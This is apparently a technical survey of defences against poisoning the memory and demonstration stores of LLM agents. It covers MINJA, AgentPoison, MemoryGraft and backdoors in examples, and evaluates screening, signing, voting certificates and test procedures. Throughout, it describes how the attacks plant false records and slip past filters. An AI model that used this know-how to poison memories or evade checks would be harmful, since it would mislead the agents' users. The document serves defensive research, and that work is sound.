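An agent can't retrieve a record that never entered its store, copy it into new records or turn it into a skill. But every check on new records rejects some good examples or adds work. The operator has to decide who may write to the store, what counts as evidence that a task succeeded, how to screen new records, what to note about their origin, and how to remove a bad record that gets in anyway.

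### Who may write

The strictest choice is to let only staff change the store. This stops MINJA, in which an ordinary user leads the agent to save records that swap one patient or product for another, and every other attack that relies on the agent saving its own work. However, it also prevents the agent from learning from experience. Such learning raised the success rate by 16 percentage points in the household game that Sarukkai and colleagues used.

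A less strict option is to give each user a separate memory. A MINJA attacker would then have to break into each victim's account, and could probably do more direct harm with that access. The main drawback is that users no longer benefit from each other's experience.

Separate memories don't help when the attack arrives in the victim's own inbox. In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) planted false information in emails and calendar invitations sent to personal assistants. Across five agent designs and four language models, the assistants stored this information about 98% of the time, and it later changed their behaviour about 60% of the time.

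The agent's own rules for saving also affect how often malicious content enters memory. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports attacks through web pages, files and emails on OpenClaw, which saves sparingly, and Hermes, which saves freely. Both agents ran on the same model. Malicious content reached memory in 34% of cases on OpenClaw and 67% on Hermes. For invented records of past successes, the attack closest to a poisoned demonstration, the rates were 32% and 73%. The agents followed those saved records in a later session 12% and 35% of the time, so the whole attack worked in about 4% of cases on OpenClaw and 26% on Hermes.

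The rules for saving account for only part of that gap, because Hermes loads its memory into every session while OpenClaw has to search for it. The study didn't measure how much useful experience OpenClaw missed by being cautious.

### What counts as success

Asking the user to approve each record can help against outsiders, but it doesn't stop MINJA, where the attacker is the user. If an assistant asks whether to save a colleague's new email address, the user may notice that the colleague never mentioned one. Asking each time interrupts users, and they may start to approve records without reading them. For a shared store, someone other than the person who made the request should approve the record.

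A program can make some checks on its own. Sunil and colleagues suggest comparing any redirection from one patient to another with a trusted database. A simpler version would check that the patient number in the request matches the one in the agent's database query. This would stop MINJA's patient swaps without another model call, and clever wording wouldn't get around it. But someone has to write such a check for each kind of task, and it would also flag legitimate changes, such as when the hospital has merged two files.

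Storing the result of each check with the record also helps. *MemGuard* (2026) stores the verifier's verdict and confidence, and later uses them to decide which records to retrieve, merge or retire. It outperformed the strongest competing memory method in all 16 combinations of model and benchmark, by 5.3 to 7.9 percentage points on one set of web tasks. These figures measure task success, not resistance to attack, but they suggest that careful record-keeping needn't reduce an agent's task performance.

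### Screening new records

Dong and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o could spot MINJA's requests. They tried a targeted prompt, which described the trick used on the health agent, and a general one, which asked the model to flag any potential risk. The last two columns of the table show what the general prompt's results would give for 1,000 requests, 10 of them malicious.

| Agent | Attacks caught, targeted prompt | Attacks caught, general prompt | Harmless requests flagged, general prompt | Caught per 1,000 requests | False alarms per 1,000 requests |
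|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health, MIMIC-III | 131 of 135 | 123 of 135 | 34 of 50 | 9 | 673 |
| Health, eICU | 130 of 135 | 121 of 135 | 3 of 50 | 9 | 59 |
| Shopping | 0 of 135 | 53 of 135 | 0 of 50 | 4 | 0 |
| Question answering | 0 of 90 | 29 of 90 | 2 of 50 | 3 | 40 |

For MIMIC-III, the calculation is:

attacks caught = 10 × 123/135 ≈ 9

false alarms = 990 × 34/50 ≈ 673

About one flagged record in 75 would be an attack. A reviewer who spent a minute on each would need more than 11 hours to find nine attacks. Answering the requests without saving the flagged records would be less disruptive, but the memory would lose about two-thirds of its honest records.

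The same agent on eICU would produce far fewer false alarms, but the paper doesn't explain why. The samples of harmless requests are small, so the shopping agent's result of zero false alarms is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%, or 59 false alarms. The paper gives no false-alarm figures for the targeted prompt.

It is also unclear which versions of the attack GPT-4o read. MINJA's final requests contain no suspicious text, so no screening prompt could catch the attack from those requests alone. A screener should therefore also read the agent's reasoning, which still contains the false link.

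The false-alarm rate depends heavily on the system and its traffic. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) tested a similar screen on ordinary conversations without attacks. The model flagged 9 of 2,250 messages, the same three in each of three runs. At that rate, 990 harmless requests would produce about four false alarms. The screen added 1.5% to the agent's token use and caused no detectable loss of accuracy, although the test could have missed a loss of a few points. The study didn't test whether the screen would catch an attack.

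Detectors built for prompt injection (instructions hidden in the model's input) miss many memory attacks. Dash and colleagues tested four detectors, and the best, PromptArmor, caught 68% of memory attacks and flagged 1% of harmless inputs. It caught 84% of the attacks that contained explicit commands or similar signals, but only 43% of those that looked like ordinary facts or experiences, as most poisoned examples do.

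Jifeng Gao, Kang Xia and colleagues (2026) made a wider comparison using a benchmark of 1,227 cases. Their benchmark is also called *MemPoison* but is unrelated to the attack by Wang and colleagues. The table shows averages over ten language models, and its attack columns show how often the agent gave the attacker's answer.

| Defence | One bad record (%) | Attack split over several records (%) | Record dormant until a certain context (%) | Accuracy without attack (%) |
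|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4 | 51.7 | 76.7 | 94.4 |
| Language model judges each new record | 12.1 | 22.4 | 19.2 | 93.8 |
| Consistency check before saving | 4.8 | 22.5 | 27.8 | 93.7 |
| Embedding novelty filter | 41.1 | 20.4 | 54.1 | 94.0 |
| Combination of defences | 3.9 | 11.6 | 14.2 | 93.8 |
| Perplexity filter | 50.5 | 45.2 | 68.8 | 61.3 |

Checks on entry work best when a single record is harmful by itself, and less well when each record looks harmless and does damage only in combination with others or in a certain context. The perplexity filter, which rejects text that is improbable under a language model, did badly on both kinds of record. These results probably overstate how well the defences work, because the cases were fixed in advance and no attacker adapted to the defences. The cases were also facts, preferences, instructions and task states rather than worked examples,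 which might give different results.

A numerical trust score doesn't keep malicious records out if an attacker can get the model to score them highly. Sunil and colleagues had a model score each candidate record for safety and relevance, with help from pattern checks and the correct answers to the test questions. GPT-4o-mini rejected all 23 candidates, including harmless ones, which left the memory empty. Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted 82 of 151, including 54 malicious ones. Every accepted record scored 1.0 and every rejected one scored 0.4 or less, so moving the threshold between those values would not have changed which records were accepted.

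Another option is to compare related records with each other. A-MemGuard compares their reasoning, and *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) reports that it stops over 95% of attacks with about 15% overhead. But *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) reports that it fails once an attacker has planted enough consistent records to form a majority. MINJA's attacker, who sent 75 requests about one patient, might well plant that many.

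### Why embedding filters miss these records

Dong and colleagues also considered removing suspicious records by their position in the embedding space, but found malicious and honest records too mixed together for similarity to separate them. This is expected, because a finished MINJA record pairs an ordinary question with mistaken reasoning, and the retriever only returns records that are close to real requests.

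In the support-ticket store from the first section, a filter that removes unusual records would delete two honest tickets before the planted one. The planted ticket, with the words "unknown", "charge" and "card", has a similarity of 0.87 to its nearest honest neighbour. The two honest tickets, about a failed password reset and a crashing app, share no words with any other ticket, so their highest similarity is 0.

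Embedding filters make more sense against AgentPoison, whose trigger is designed to move planted records into an empty part of the embedding space. An operator could use a filter against this attack, but it would probably also remove rare, legitimate examples.

### Recording where a record came from

The *MemoryGraft* paper's untested proposal is for agents to sign their own records. After a task passes its checks, the agent computes a signature σ and stores it with the request q and the reasoning R:

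σ = Sign(H(q ‖ R), K_private)

Here ‖ joins the two texts, H is a hash function that condenses them into a short fingerprint, and K_private is a secret key. At retrieval, the system checks σ with the matching public key and discards any record that fails. This should stop attackers who write directly to the store, as in AgentPoison, and anyone who changes a label after the agent has saved it.

A signature proves that the agent wrote a record but doesn't show that the record is safe. In a MINJA attack, the agent writes the bad records itself, so it would sign them all. *MemoryGraft*'s own attack might also pass the signature check if the code the agent runs can request signatures.

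The formula also covers only the request and the reasoning, so a signed record would still pass if someone with access to the storage copied it into another user's memory or restored it after the operator had deleted it. Signing the user, store and date as well would prevent copying, and a list of withdrawn records would stop deleted ones from being restored. The operator would also have to protect the key and find a way to approve older records and examples written by staff.

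An agent can accidentally hide a record's origin. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) describes an agent that reads an untrusted web page and saves a summary in its own words. The summary then looks like the agent's own memory, so the origin label has to reflect everything the agent read while producing the record.

Once the system knows the origin, it needs a rule for using it. Torres and colleagues propose three storage policies of increasing strictness. In the middle one, a language model gives each candidate four scores from 0 to 1, and a program combines them:

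usefulness = 0.6 × utility + 0.4 × trust

vulnerability = type × (1 − origin)

The agent saves a record if its usefulness is above 0.4 and its vulnerability is below 0.6. The type score is 1.0 for an instruction, 0.7 for a workflow and 0.1 for contact information. An untrusted email has an origin score of 0.2, so an instruction in one has a vulnerability of 1.0 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.8, and the agent rejects it. A workflow, the type most like a demonstration, has a vulnerability of 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, and the agent saves it if it seems useful. A colleague's false new address, the paper's own example of an attack, has a vulnerability of only 0.08.

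The strictest policy should catch both, because it rejects anything that could change the agent's behaviour. But demonstrations are meant to change behaviour, so this policy might also reject most good examples. Torres and colleagues report that their defence greatly reduced successful attacks with little loss of usefulness, but their assistants mostly stored facts rather than demonstrations.

Some systems only add a written label telling the model where a text came from. *The Envelope Layer* (Han, 2026) tested malicious messages between agents and found that a strongly worded warning about an untrusted source raised the model's refusal rate by 56 to 61 percentage points. The warning helped less when the attacker forged the message's origin. Memories of similar actions succeeding made the model more likely to comply, and memory had a larger effect than any label. A warning label is worth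 adding, but a few false records of success in the memory might outweigh it.

### Following links between memories

*MAPLE-Guard* (Xiong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tracks how records move through a team of agents. It checks a record when an agent writes it, retrieves it, moves it from private to shared memory, or reuses it after another agent has shared it. A record derived from an untrusted one inherits part of its risk.

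The risk score is a weighted sum of eight signals, each between 0 and 1. Origin has a weight of 0.24 and the history of earlier handovers 0.20. Most of the rest covers suspicious wording, such as a record's claim that someone has validated it. The guard keeps a record out of shared memory at a score of 0.34 and out of prompts at 0.48. A record with the worst origin and history but no other warning signs scores 0.44, so on this score alone the agent could keep using it but not share it. Additional rules can block it earlier.

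The table shows results for teams of eight agents, three of them malicious, before and after adding the guard. A "damaged answer" is one from an honest agent that retrieved a poisoned record and then failed the task.

| Attack | Model | Tasks solved (%) | Damaged answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MINJA | Qwen3.5 | 46.7 → 89.5 | 51.4 → 0.3 |
| MINJA | Gemma 4 | 22.0 → 56.2 | 75.1 → 5.8 |
| *MemoryGraft* | Qwen3.5 | 54.0 → 74.3 | 38.2 → 0.9 |
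| *MemoryGraft* | Gemma 4 | 38.2 → 42.3 | 67.8 → 0.7 |
| AgentPoison | Qwen3.5 | 42.5 → 99.8 | 34.7 → 0.2 |
| AgentPoison | Gemma 4 | 24.1 → 95.3 | 68.8 → 0.0 |

The figures for damaged answers include failures that would have happened anyway. Undefended Gemma teams solved 38.2% of tasks under *MemoryGraft*, but only 34.2% in a separate test with no attack and a different communication pattern. The attack probably did little harm there, so the guard had little to repair. The MINJA results are more convincing because the defended teams solved about as many tasks as undefended teams did without an attack (88.5% for Qwen and 56.5% for Gemma).

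Of the four checks, the one before sharing mattered most. Without it, the share of tasks solved under *MemoryGraft* fell from 73.6% to 60.0%. An operator who can run only one check should probably choose that one.

The guard also learned from the benchmark's reference answers whether each task had succeeded, and a real guard may not have this feedback. In one experiment, the share of tasks solved fell from 88.4% to 67.7% without it. The attackers didn't know about the guard, and its wording rules are fixed patterns that an informed attacker could avoid. When there was no attack, the guard changed the share of tasks solved by between −1.5 and +7.0 percentage points. Its checks needed no extra model calls.

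### Finding and removing a bad record

When someone reports a wrong answer, the operator can replay the request, leaving out one retrieved record at a time. If the answer changes, the omitted record may have caused the error. With five records, this takes five runs, plus ten more to leave out each pair in turn, in case the attack is split between two records. Each run may need repeating.

Jifeng Gao and colleagues used the same idea to study their attacks. Removing the planted records turned 89% to 96% of the bad answers into good ones. They already knew which records to remove, so the result shows that removal works once the operator has found them.

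*SkillJack* showed that skills made from a bad record can keep working after the record is gone, so the operator also has to find whatever was made from it. To make this possible, the operator should log which records the agent retrieved for each task and which went into each rule or skill. *MemoryGraft*'s false successes stay in use until someone purges the store, and this log allows a more selective clean-up.

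However, deleting every descendant would remove far too many clean records. If five later tasks retrieve each record, one planted record can have up to 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 descendants after three generations. At the invented rates from the previous section, where each bad record leads to 1.5 more, only about seven of them would contain the bad step. It makes more sense to quarantine all the descendants, search them for the bad step, and return the clean ones. Restoring a backup from before the attack is quicker but loses everything the agent has learned since.

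Researchers have begun to propose ways to repair poisoned memories, for example in *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026). Automatic expiry does not remove the need to find the bad records, because, as Dong and colleagues point out, an attacker can plant a record just before the victim's request. Sunil and colleagues tried lowering the trust scores of older records, but all 54 malicious records that Gemini had accepted stayed above the threshold in a simulated retrieval.

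## Limiting the harm of a bad example after retrieval

Some bad examples will pass any check on entry, and some of those will match a request closely enough to reach the prompt. The operator can then only lower the chance that the model follows them, by adding better examples, cleaning up the request, ranking risky records lower, or preventing any single example from deciding the answer. Only the last method comes with a proof, and an attacker can sometimes violate the conditions the proof depends on.

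### Adding altered examples to the store

Adversarial training fine-tunes a model on deliberately altered inputs so that it learns to handle them. DARD, the alternative that Yu and colleagues propose, takes less compute because it adds the altered inputs to the example store and leaves the model unchanged. When a request contains typos or odd synonyms, the retriever can then find demonstrations with similar changes.

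The researchers ran TextBugger, TextFooler and BERT-Attack on the training examples that a retriever had picked for their test requests, and kept the 16,206 altered versions that fooled the model. They allowed only one version of any example, original or altered, in each prompt. Without that rule, most of the retrieved examples were variants of the same few originals, and both accuracy and robustness fell.

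The test covered one dataset, RTE, and the same three attacks on the user's input, but no poisoned examples. The table compares each retriever with and without the defense, averaged over the three attacks. The last column converts the success rates, which measure relative loss, back into accuracy.

| Retriever | Attack success without DARD (%) | Attack success with DARD (%) | Accuracy under attack, without → with (%) |
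|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 74.1 | 63.0 | 18.5 → 27.5 |
| SBERT | 88.2 | 58.5 | 8.5 → 29.9 |
| Instructor | 82.5 | 71.7 | 12.8 → 20.2 |

The abstract's figure of a 15% reduction seems to come from comparing SBERT with DARD to BM25 without it. DARD raised SBERT's accuracy under attack by about 30 points and that of the other two retrievers by about 11 each. Accuracy without an attack changed by at most 3 points. DARD reduced the damage but didn't make the system usable, since no defended system scored above 30% on RTE under attack and guessing would score about 50%.

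Adversarial training did about as well as SBERT with DARD. Its attack success rate was slightly worse, at 60.5%, but its benign accuracy was higher, so it kept 30.5% accuracy under attack.

The paper reports conflicting sample counts for RTE. Its description of DARD gives 872 test requests and 7,293 distinct training examples, while its table of datasets lists 277 and 2,489. SST-2 has 872 test items, so the researchers may have mixed up the two datasets. The size of the augmented store is therefore unclear.

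DARD does not remove or outvote a demonstration with a wrong label. It might also make an audit harder, because an attacker's typos would be harder to spot in a store full of deliberate ones. The rule of one version per prompt looks more useful against poisoning. If an attacker planted ten near-copies of the same ticket, only one would get into the prompt, provided the system could recognise them as copies.

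### Adding clean examples to the prompt

*ICLShield* is a defence against backdoors such as ICLAttack. It builds on the hypothesis, mentioned earlier, that the model learns both the real task and the attacker's rule:

p(y | S, x) = p(y | x, task) · p(task | S, x) + p(y | x, rule) · p(rule | S, x)

S is the set of demonstrations, x the request and y the answer. The paper assumes that the task always leads to the correct answer, and that the rule always leads to the attacker's answer when the trigger is present. The chance of a successful attack then depends only on how strongly the model believes in the task relative to the rule, and the paper derives an upper bound:

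chance of attack ≤ 1 / (1 + R), where R = p(task | S) / p(rule | S)

Each demonstration changes R:

R ∝ R₀ · aᵐ · cⁿ

R₀ is the ratio before the model has seen any demonstrations. Each of the m poisoned demonstrations multiplies it by a, which is below 1, and each of the n clean ones multiplies it by c. The defender can't change R₀ or the poisoned demonstrations, but can add clean ones. Suppose R starts at 1/9, which gives a bound of 90%, and each clean demonstration doubles R. Three clean demonstrations lower the bound to 53%, and six lower it to 12%.

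However, c may be close to 1. An effective backdoor rule gives the right answer whenever the trigger is absent, so an ordinary clean example fits the rule as well as it fits the task. An example that resembles the trigger but has the correct label would be more informative, because the rule would mislabel it.

Since the defender doesn't know the trigger, ICLShield picks half of its clean examples for their similarity to the suspect demonstrations, which presumably contain the trigger. For the other half, it picks the examples whose correct label the model predicts most confidently when the suspect demonstrations are in the prompt.

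The bound does not certify a limit for each request, because the proof averages over requests and the chance of attack on a particular one can be higher. The proof also treats the probabilities the model assigns to the task and to the rule as independent, although the hypothesis implies that they add up to one. If they do, the proof's other assumptions make the "upper bound" equal to the average chance of attack, with some requests above it and some below. The theory is better read as an explanation of why clean examples should help.

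They usually helped. The table shows some of the results, including the weakest. AG's News is a set of news stories on four topics.

| Attack and task | Model | Attack success, without → with ICLShield (%) | Benign accuracy, without → with (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLAttack, SST-2 | LLaMA-2-7B | 93.3 → 33.1 | 92.6 → 93.4 |
| ICLAttack, SST-2 | LLaMA-3-8B | 47.6 → 17.2 | 94.7 → 94.4 |
| ICLAttack, SST-2 | OPT-66B | 100.0 → 76.4 | 87.6 → 68.6 |
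| ICLAttack, AG's News | GPT-Neo-2.7B | 97.0 → 9.3 | 69.3 → 53.8 |
| BadChain, GSM8K | LLaMA-2-7B | 86.3 → 14.9 | not reported |
| BadChain, GSM8K | LLaMA-3-8B | 98.3 → 64.3 | not reported |

Across all its tests of open models, the paper reports that attack success fell by an average of 29 percentage points. Benign accuracy fell most on AG's News, by an average of 12 points across the four models tested. The selection does not use labels, so the added examples may have favoured some topics over others.

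The paper also reports success with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, but there was little to defend against because ICLAttack succeeded only 6% to 12% of the time on those models without any defence.

Much of ICLShield's benefit may come from including clean examples, however they are chosen. On GPT-Neo-1.3B, it lowered attack success on SST-2 from 92% to 36%, and randomly chosen clean examples did only about 9 points worse. An operator could build a simple version of this defence by adding a few staff-checked examples to every prompt. In the ICLShield paper, the gains levelled off after six examples. The position of the examples also needs testing, because in Liu's experiment it determined whether a correct demonstration helped.

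The defence's main requirement is a set of examples that the attacker can't have touched. If the store may have been tampered with, the operator has to keep that set somewhere else. The experiments used fixed demonstrations and attackers who didn't know about the defence. An attacker who did know could plant more examples or choose a trigger unlike anything in the clean set.

### Filtering and rephrasing the request

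If an attack needs a trigger, the operator can try to remove the trigger from the request. One method measures perplexity, which is how surprising a text is to a language model:

perplexity = exp( −(1/T) · Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁) )

One filter computes the perplexity of a request over its tokens and rejects the request if the perplexity exceeds a threshold. Another method has a language model rephrase the request before the system uses it, to try to remove the trigger.

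Chen and colleagues tested both defences against AgentPoison. The table shows end-to-end attack success rates. The undefended figures are for GPT-3.5 with one of the two retrievers, and we assume the defence tests used the same set-up.

| Attack | Driving: no defence (%) | Driving: filter (%) | Driving: rephrasing (%) | Questions: no defence (%) | Questions: filter (%) | Questions: rephrasing (%) |
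|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 37.8 | 4.6 | 13.2 | 38.4 | 24.0 | 28.0 |
| BadChain | 44.0 | 43.0 | 36.9 | 52.9 | 42.0 | 36.0 |
| AgentPoison | 56.8 | 47.2 | 50.0 | 58.6 | 61.2 | 62.0 |

The filter stopped most GCG attacks on the driving agent, because GCG's triggers are strings of nonsense. AgentPoison's readability limit kept the average perplexity of driving requests at 14.8, compared with 36.6 without it. AgentPoison still succeeded in 47% to 62% of cases under either defence. The question-answering rates again include ordinary mistakes, but show no sign that either defence helped.

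Rephrasing worked much better on the health agent, a result that appears only in the paper's appendix. The rate at which planted records filled the prompt fell from 98.9% to 34.0%, and end-to-end attack success fell from 58.3% to 17.0%. Benign accuracy was 75.1%, slightly higher than without the defence. This agent's two-token trigger was unrelated to the medical question, so a model asked to rewrite the question was likely to drop it. Rephrasing adds one model call and seems worth trying, although an attacker who expects it can choose trigger words that fit the request.

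*ICLShield* tested two similar defences against ICLAttack and BadChain. ONION deletes the words that make a text improbable, and back-translation translates the text into another language and back. On average, ONION lowered attack success by only 3.5 points and back-translation by only 3.1. ONION raised ICLAttack's success against LLaMA-3-8B on SST-2 from 47.6% to 60.1%.

None of these methods can help against MINJA or *MemoryGraft*, which need no trigger in the request.

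### Ranking records by risk

The operator can also make risky records less likely to reach the prompt by subtracting a penalty from their similarity:

score = similarity − λ · risk

The risk score might come from a language model, a list of dangerous actions, or the record's origin. The weight λ sets how much similarity the system gives up for safety. The system has to fetch more than k candidates and keep the best k after applying the penalty, because if it only reorders the k records it already has, every bad one still reaches the prompt.

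In the support-ticket example, the planted ticket had a similarity of 0.87 and pushed out a genuine fraud ticket whose similarity was 0.50. Suppose λ is 0.5 and the genuine tickets have a risk of 0. If the planted ticket's risk is 0.8, its score falls to 0.47, and the genuine ticket returns to the top three. If its risk is 0.2, it scores 0.77 and still ranks first.

The low score is more realistic, because the ticket looks genuine. The method should do better against the records in *MemoryGraft*, whose unsafe shortcuts are easier to recognise. The agent in that paper also runs two searches, which together often return more than k candidates to choose from. But we know of no test of this kind of ranking on poisoned demonstrations. MAPLE-Guard uses a similar score, but to block records outright rather than rank them.

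### Letting each example vote

The defences described so far put all the demonstrations in one prompt, where a single bad one can influence everything the model writes. RobustRAG instead runs the model once for each retrieved example, with only that example and the request in the prompt, and then takes the most common answer. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method for passages of text, but it can also work with demonstrations. (This is not the Xiang who led the work on BadChain.)

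A corrupted example can now change only its own vote. Let n₁ be the number of votes for the leading answer and n₂ the number for the runner-up, and suppose the attacker corrupts r examples. At worst, each corrupted example moves a vote from the leader to the runner-up. The leader still wins if

n₁ − r > n₂ + r, which means n₁ − n₂ ≥ 2r + 1

If the vote is 6 to 2, one corrupted example can at most shift it to 5 to 3, so the answer can't change. Two can make it 4 to 4, and the outcome then depends on how the system breaks ties. The proof holds whatever the corrupted examples contain, so it also covers new attacks.

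| Votes | Lead | Corrupted examples the answer is certain to survive | Corrupted examples that could force a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 0 | 8 | 3 | 4 |
| 7 to 1 | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| 6 to 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 to 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

In the support-ticket example, the vote among the genuine tickets was two to one for fraud, and a single planted ticket reversed the result. A one-vote lead can't guarantee protection against even one corrupted example, so with three votes, only a unanimous result is guaranteed to survive.

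The certificate is stronger if the attacker can add examples but can't alter existing ones. Each added example then pushes out the lowest-ranked one, so the attacker can't choose which one to replace. Suppose the votes are 6 to 2 and the two dissenting examples rank seventh and eighth. Three planted examples would replace both dissenters and one supporter, and the original answer would still win 5 to 3, so it survives three planted examples instead of one.

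Xiang and colleagues calculate their certificates in advance, using clean passages and questions with known answers. An operator can also use the winning answer's lead to check live requests, where some of the votes may already be corrupt. If the vote is 6 to 2 and at most one of the eight examples is bad, replacing that example with a good one would leave the vote at 5 to 3 or better, so a clean store would have produced the same answer.

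The certificate requires the model to give the same answer whenever it sees the same prompt, so the researchers had it always pick the most probable next token. The certificate guarantees only that the answer stays the same, which means that an answer that is wrong on a clean store can still be certified.

### How much the vote protects

RobustRAG's most relevant test used multiple-choice questions about the news, with ten passages per question, one of them corrupt. With Llama-2-7B, voting scored 78% without an attack, compared with 79% when the model read all ten passages together. For 69% of the questions, the voting answer was correct and guaranteed to stay correct whatever the corrupt passage contained. With Mistral-7B, voting scored 81% without an attack, and 71% of the answers had this guarantee. Each figure comes from 100 questions, so the margin of error is about 8 or 9 points.

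Free-text answers are harder to count, because two correct answers may use different words. RobustRAG handles this in two ways. One extracts keywords from each answer, keeps those that appear in enough answers, and has the model write a final answer from them. The other takes the probability that the model gives each possible next token under each separate prompt, and adds these up across prompts. No prompt can add more than 1 to a token's total, so a few corrupt passages can't overturn a large enough lead.

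These methods guaranteed a correct answer for only 26% to 38% of short-answer questions. They did much better against the actual attacks in the study, since the guarantee has to hold against the worst possible attack. Prompt injection succeeded on 66% to 100% of answers from ordinary systems, and RobustRAG reduced this to 15% or less.

Ten separate calls took less than ten times as long as the ordinary system because each prompt was much shorter. Voting on multiple-choice questions increased the time from 0.38 to 0.62 seconds, and the slowest version took 3.65 times as long as the ordinary system. The slowdown might be similarly limited for agents whose records run to several pages, but a provider that charges for every call would also charge for the instructions and request repeated in each one.

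### When the attacker has most of the votes

Voting fails once corrupted examples outnumber good ones. In RobustRAG's tests, certified accuracy fell to zero when five of the ten passages were corrupt. If all eight retrieved examples are poisoned, the attacker wins the vote 8 to 0. A defender can't detect this from the votes alone, because a unanimous vote normally gives the strongest certificate in the table above. That certificate doesn't hold here because it assumes at most three corrupted examples.

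This defence was another reason Chen and colleagues counted retrievals by a strict rule. They argue that AgentPoison can easily bypass voting because it often fills the whole prompt with planted records. They didn't test this, but the argument is sound for the agents they attacked.

Retrieving many more examples than the attacker has planted would change the result. The operator could also retrieve at most one record per user account. Each account would then control at most one vote, and the certificate would count dishonest accounts instead of bad records. MINJA's attacker would need several accounts to win. This limit works only if the operator can reliably tell who contributed each record, and we don't know of anyone who has tested it.

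### What the model loses by reading examples separately

A model can work with one passage at a time because a passage often contains the whole answer to a question. Demonstrations are less useful alone, because much of their value comes from comparison. If a prompt includes both a fraud ticket and a billing ticket, the model can infer what separates them. If it includes only the billing ticket, the prompt may not show that "fraud" is a permitted label, and the model may simply repeat "billing". If this happens in every call, the vote gives the same result as counting the retrieved labels without a model.

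A partial remedy is to put a few fixed, staff-checked examples in every prompt, one for each label, and add a single retrieved example. RobustRAG's prompts similarly include fixed examples that show the model how to answer. The attacker must not be able to tamper with the fixed examples, because one bad example among them would affect every vote.

The system can also put the retrieved examples into small groups. In one test, Mistral-7B lost 7 points of accuracy when it read passages one at a time, and none when it read them in groups of three. But ten passages in groups of three make only four groups, each with one vote, so only a unanimous result can hold up against one corrupt passage.

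Some tasks need several examples at once. Xiang and colleagues do not solve the problem of questions whose answers combine facts from different passages, but they suggest splitting them into simpler questions. An agent that learns one step of a task from one record and the next step from another would have the same problem.

Agents add another difficulty, because their answers are sequences of actions. Two agents may do the same job with different code, so the system would have to compare results or vote on one action at a time. Ghitu and Wicker (2026) point out in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* that when a text is certified word by word, the certificate for each word assumes that all the earlier words are unchanged. A certificate for an agent's third action would likewise assume that the first two are unchanged, since the third depends on them.

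They also distinguish between preventing any change and preventing a particular harmful output. The second is often easier. Suppose six votes are for updating a patient's file, two for leaving it alone and none for deleting it. Two corrupted examples could force a tie between updating the file and leaving it alone. Deletion would need three to tie with updating, at three votes each, and four to win outright. An operator who mainly fears a few dangerous actions can therefore get a stronger guarantee against those actions than against errors in general.

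### Certificates for a whole example store

We know of no certificate specifically for retrieved demonstrations. Yu and colleagues call for work on certified robustness in their paper's limitations. The closest method that Ghitu and Wicker describe is FCert, which certifies classifiers that learn from a few examples. It compares feature vectors and doesn't cover a language model that reads the examples in a prompt.

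More recent work on certificates concerns retrieved passages. *ReliabilityRAG* (2025) gives more weight to documents from reliable sources and reports better long answers than earlier defences of this kind. An example store could likewise give staff-written examples more weight than those an agent saved. *PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) proposes another provable way to combine retrieved texts, partly because existing defences become unreliable when the model knows little about the subject.

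Ghitu and Wicker study poisoned training data, but their approach could also protect a whole example store. They divide the training data into separate parts, train a model on each part, and combine the models' predictions by vote. An operator could divide the example store in the same way, without training anything. A fixed rule would assign each example to a part, the retriever would search each part separately, and the model would answer once per part.

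A planted example could then change only one vote, however well it matched the request. If the health agent's store of 700 records were split into nine parts, two planted records could change at most two of the nine votes, so they could not overturn a 7 to 2 result. The model could also read several examples from the same part together, which avoids some of the loss from reading them one at a time.

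With this method, the best matches for a request would end up in different parts, so each prompt would contain weaker ones. The agent would also need nine model calls instead of one. The method protects against only a few planted records. Withstanding the 20 that AgentPoison planted in the driving agent's memory would require a lead of 41 votes, and withstanding MINJA's 75 would require a lead of 151.

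An agent that saves its own work can copy a bad step from one record into new ones. Those records may end up in other parts of the store, and each counts as another corrupted example. A certificate that covers up to two bad records would no longer hold once the agent had made a third.

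## Judging whether a system is protected

No test can show that a system is safe from every bad example. An evaluator can show how often a particular attacker succeeds, how much a defence lowers that rate, and what the defence costs honest users. The tests in earlier sections can be combined into one procedure, run on a copy of the real system:

1. Run a few hundred ordinary requests with known answers. Record the accuracy, and count how often the attacker's chosen answer appears anyway.
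2. Write down what the attacker can do: write to the store, study the retriever and the model, or influence other people's requests. Keep this fixed for all the steps that follow.
3. Attack through that access alone, and count how many attempts leave a bad record in the store.
4. Send the victim's requests. Count how often a bad record reaches the prompt, and how often bad records fill it.
5. Among the requests that retrieved a bad record, count how often the system imitates it.
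6. Count how many of all the victim's requests end in actual harm, such as a ticket in the wrong queue. Rerun the ordinary requests to see how much accuracy the system has lost.
7. Repeat everything with the defence switched on, and then with an attacker who knows how the defence works.

The separate counts show where an attack fails. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that even a retrieved memory may lack the full malicious content. If only 10% of attacks succeed, the operator needs to know whether the checks on entry are working or the retriever just happened to rank other records higher, because that ranking could change as the store grows.

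Harm also needs a strict definition. *ChemMat-AgentSafetyBench* (2026), a benchmark for chemistry and materials agents, counts memory poisoning only if the attacker's text entered the memory and the agent later read and acted on it. If the agent never read the text, a bad outcome may be an ordinary mistake.

### One test, six success rates

Suppose the support-ticket system retrieves four examples per request. Testers send it 100 reports of stolen cards, which all belong with the fraud team, before and after an attacker submits 20 tickets meant to divert such reports to billing. Before the attack, the system sends 90 reports to fraud, 3 to billing and 7 elsewhere. Afterwards, it sends 60 to fraud, 30 to billing and 10 elsewhere.

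The table applies six published measures to this invented test.

| Measure | Used by | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful injections | Dong and colleagues (MINJA) | 18 of 20 attack tickets produced the intended record | 90% |
| Target action, given retrieval | AgentPoison | 16 of the 20 requests that retrieved only planted examples went to billing | 80% |
| Share of retrieved records that are poisoned | *MemoryGraft* | 140 of 400 records | 35% |
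| Relative loss of accuracy | Yu and colleagues | (90 − 60) / 90 | 33% |
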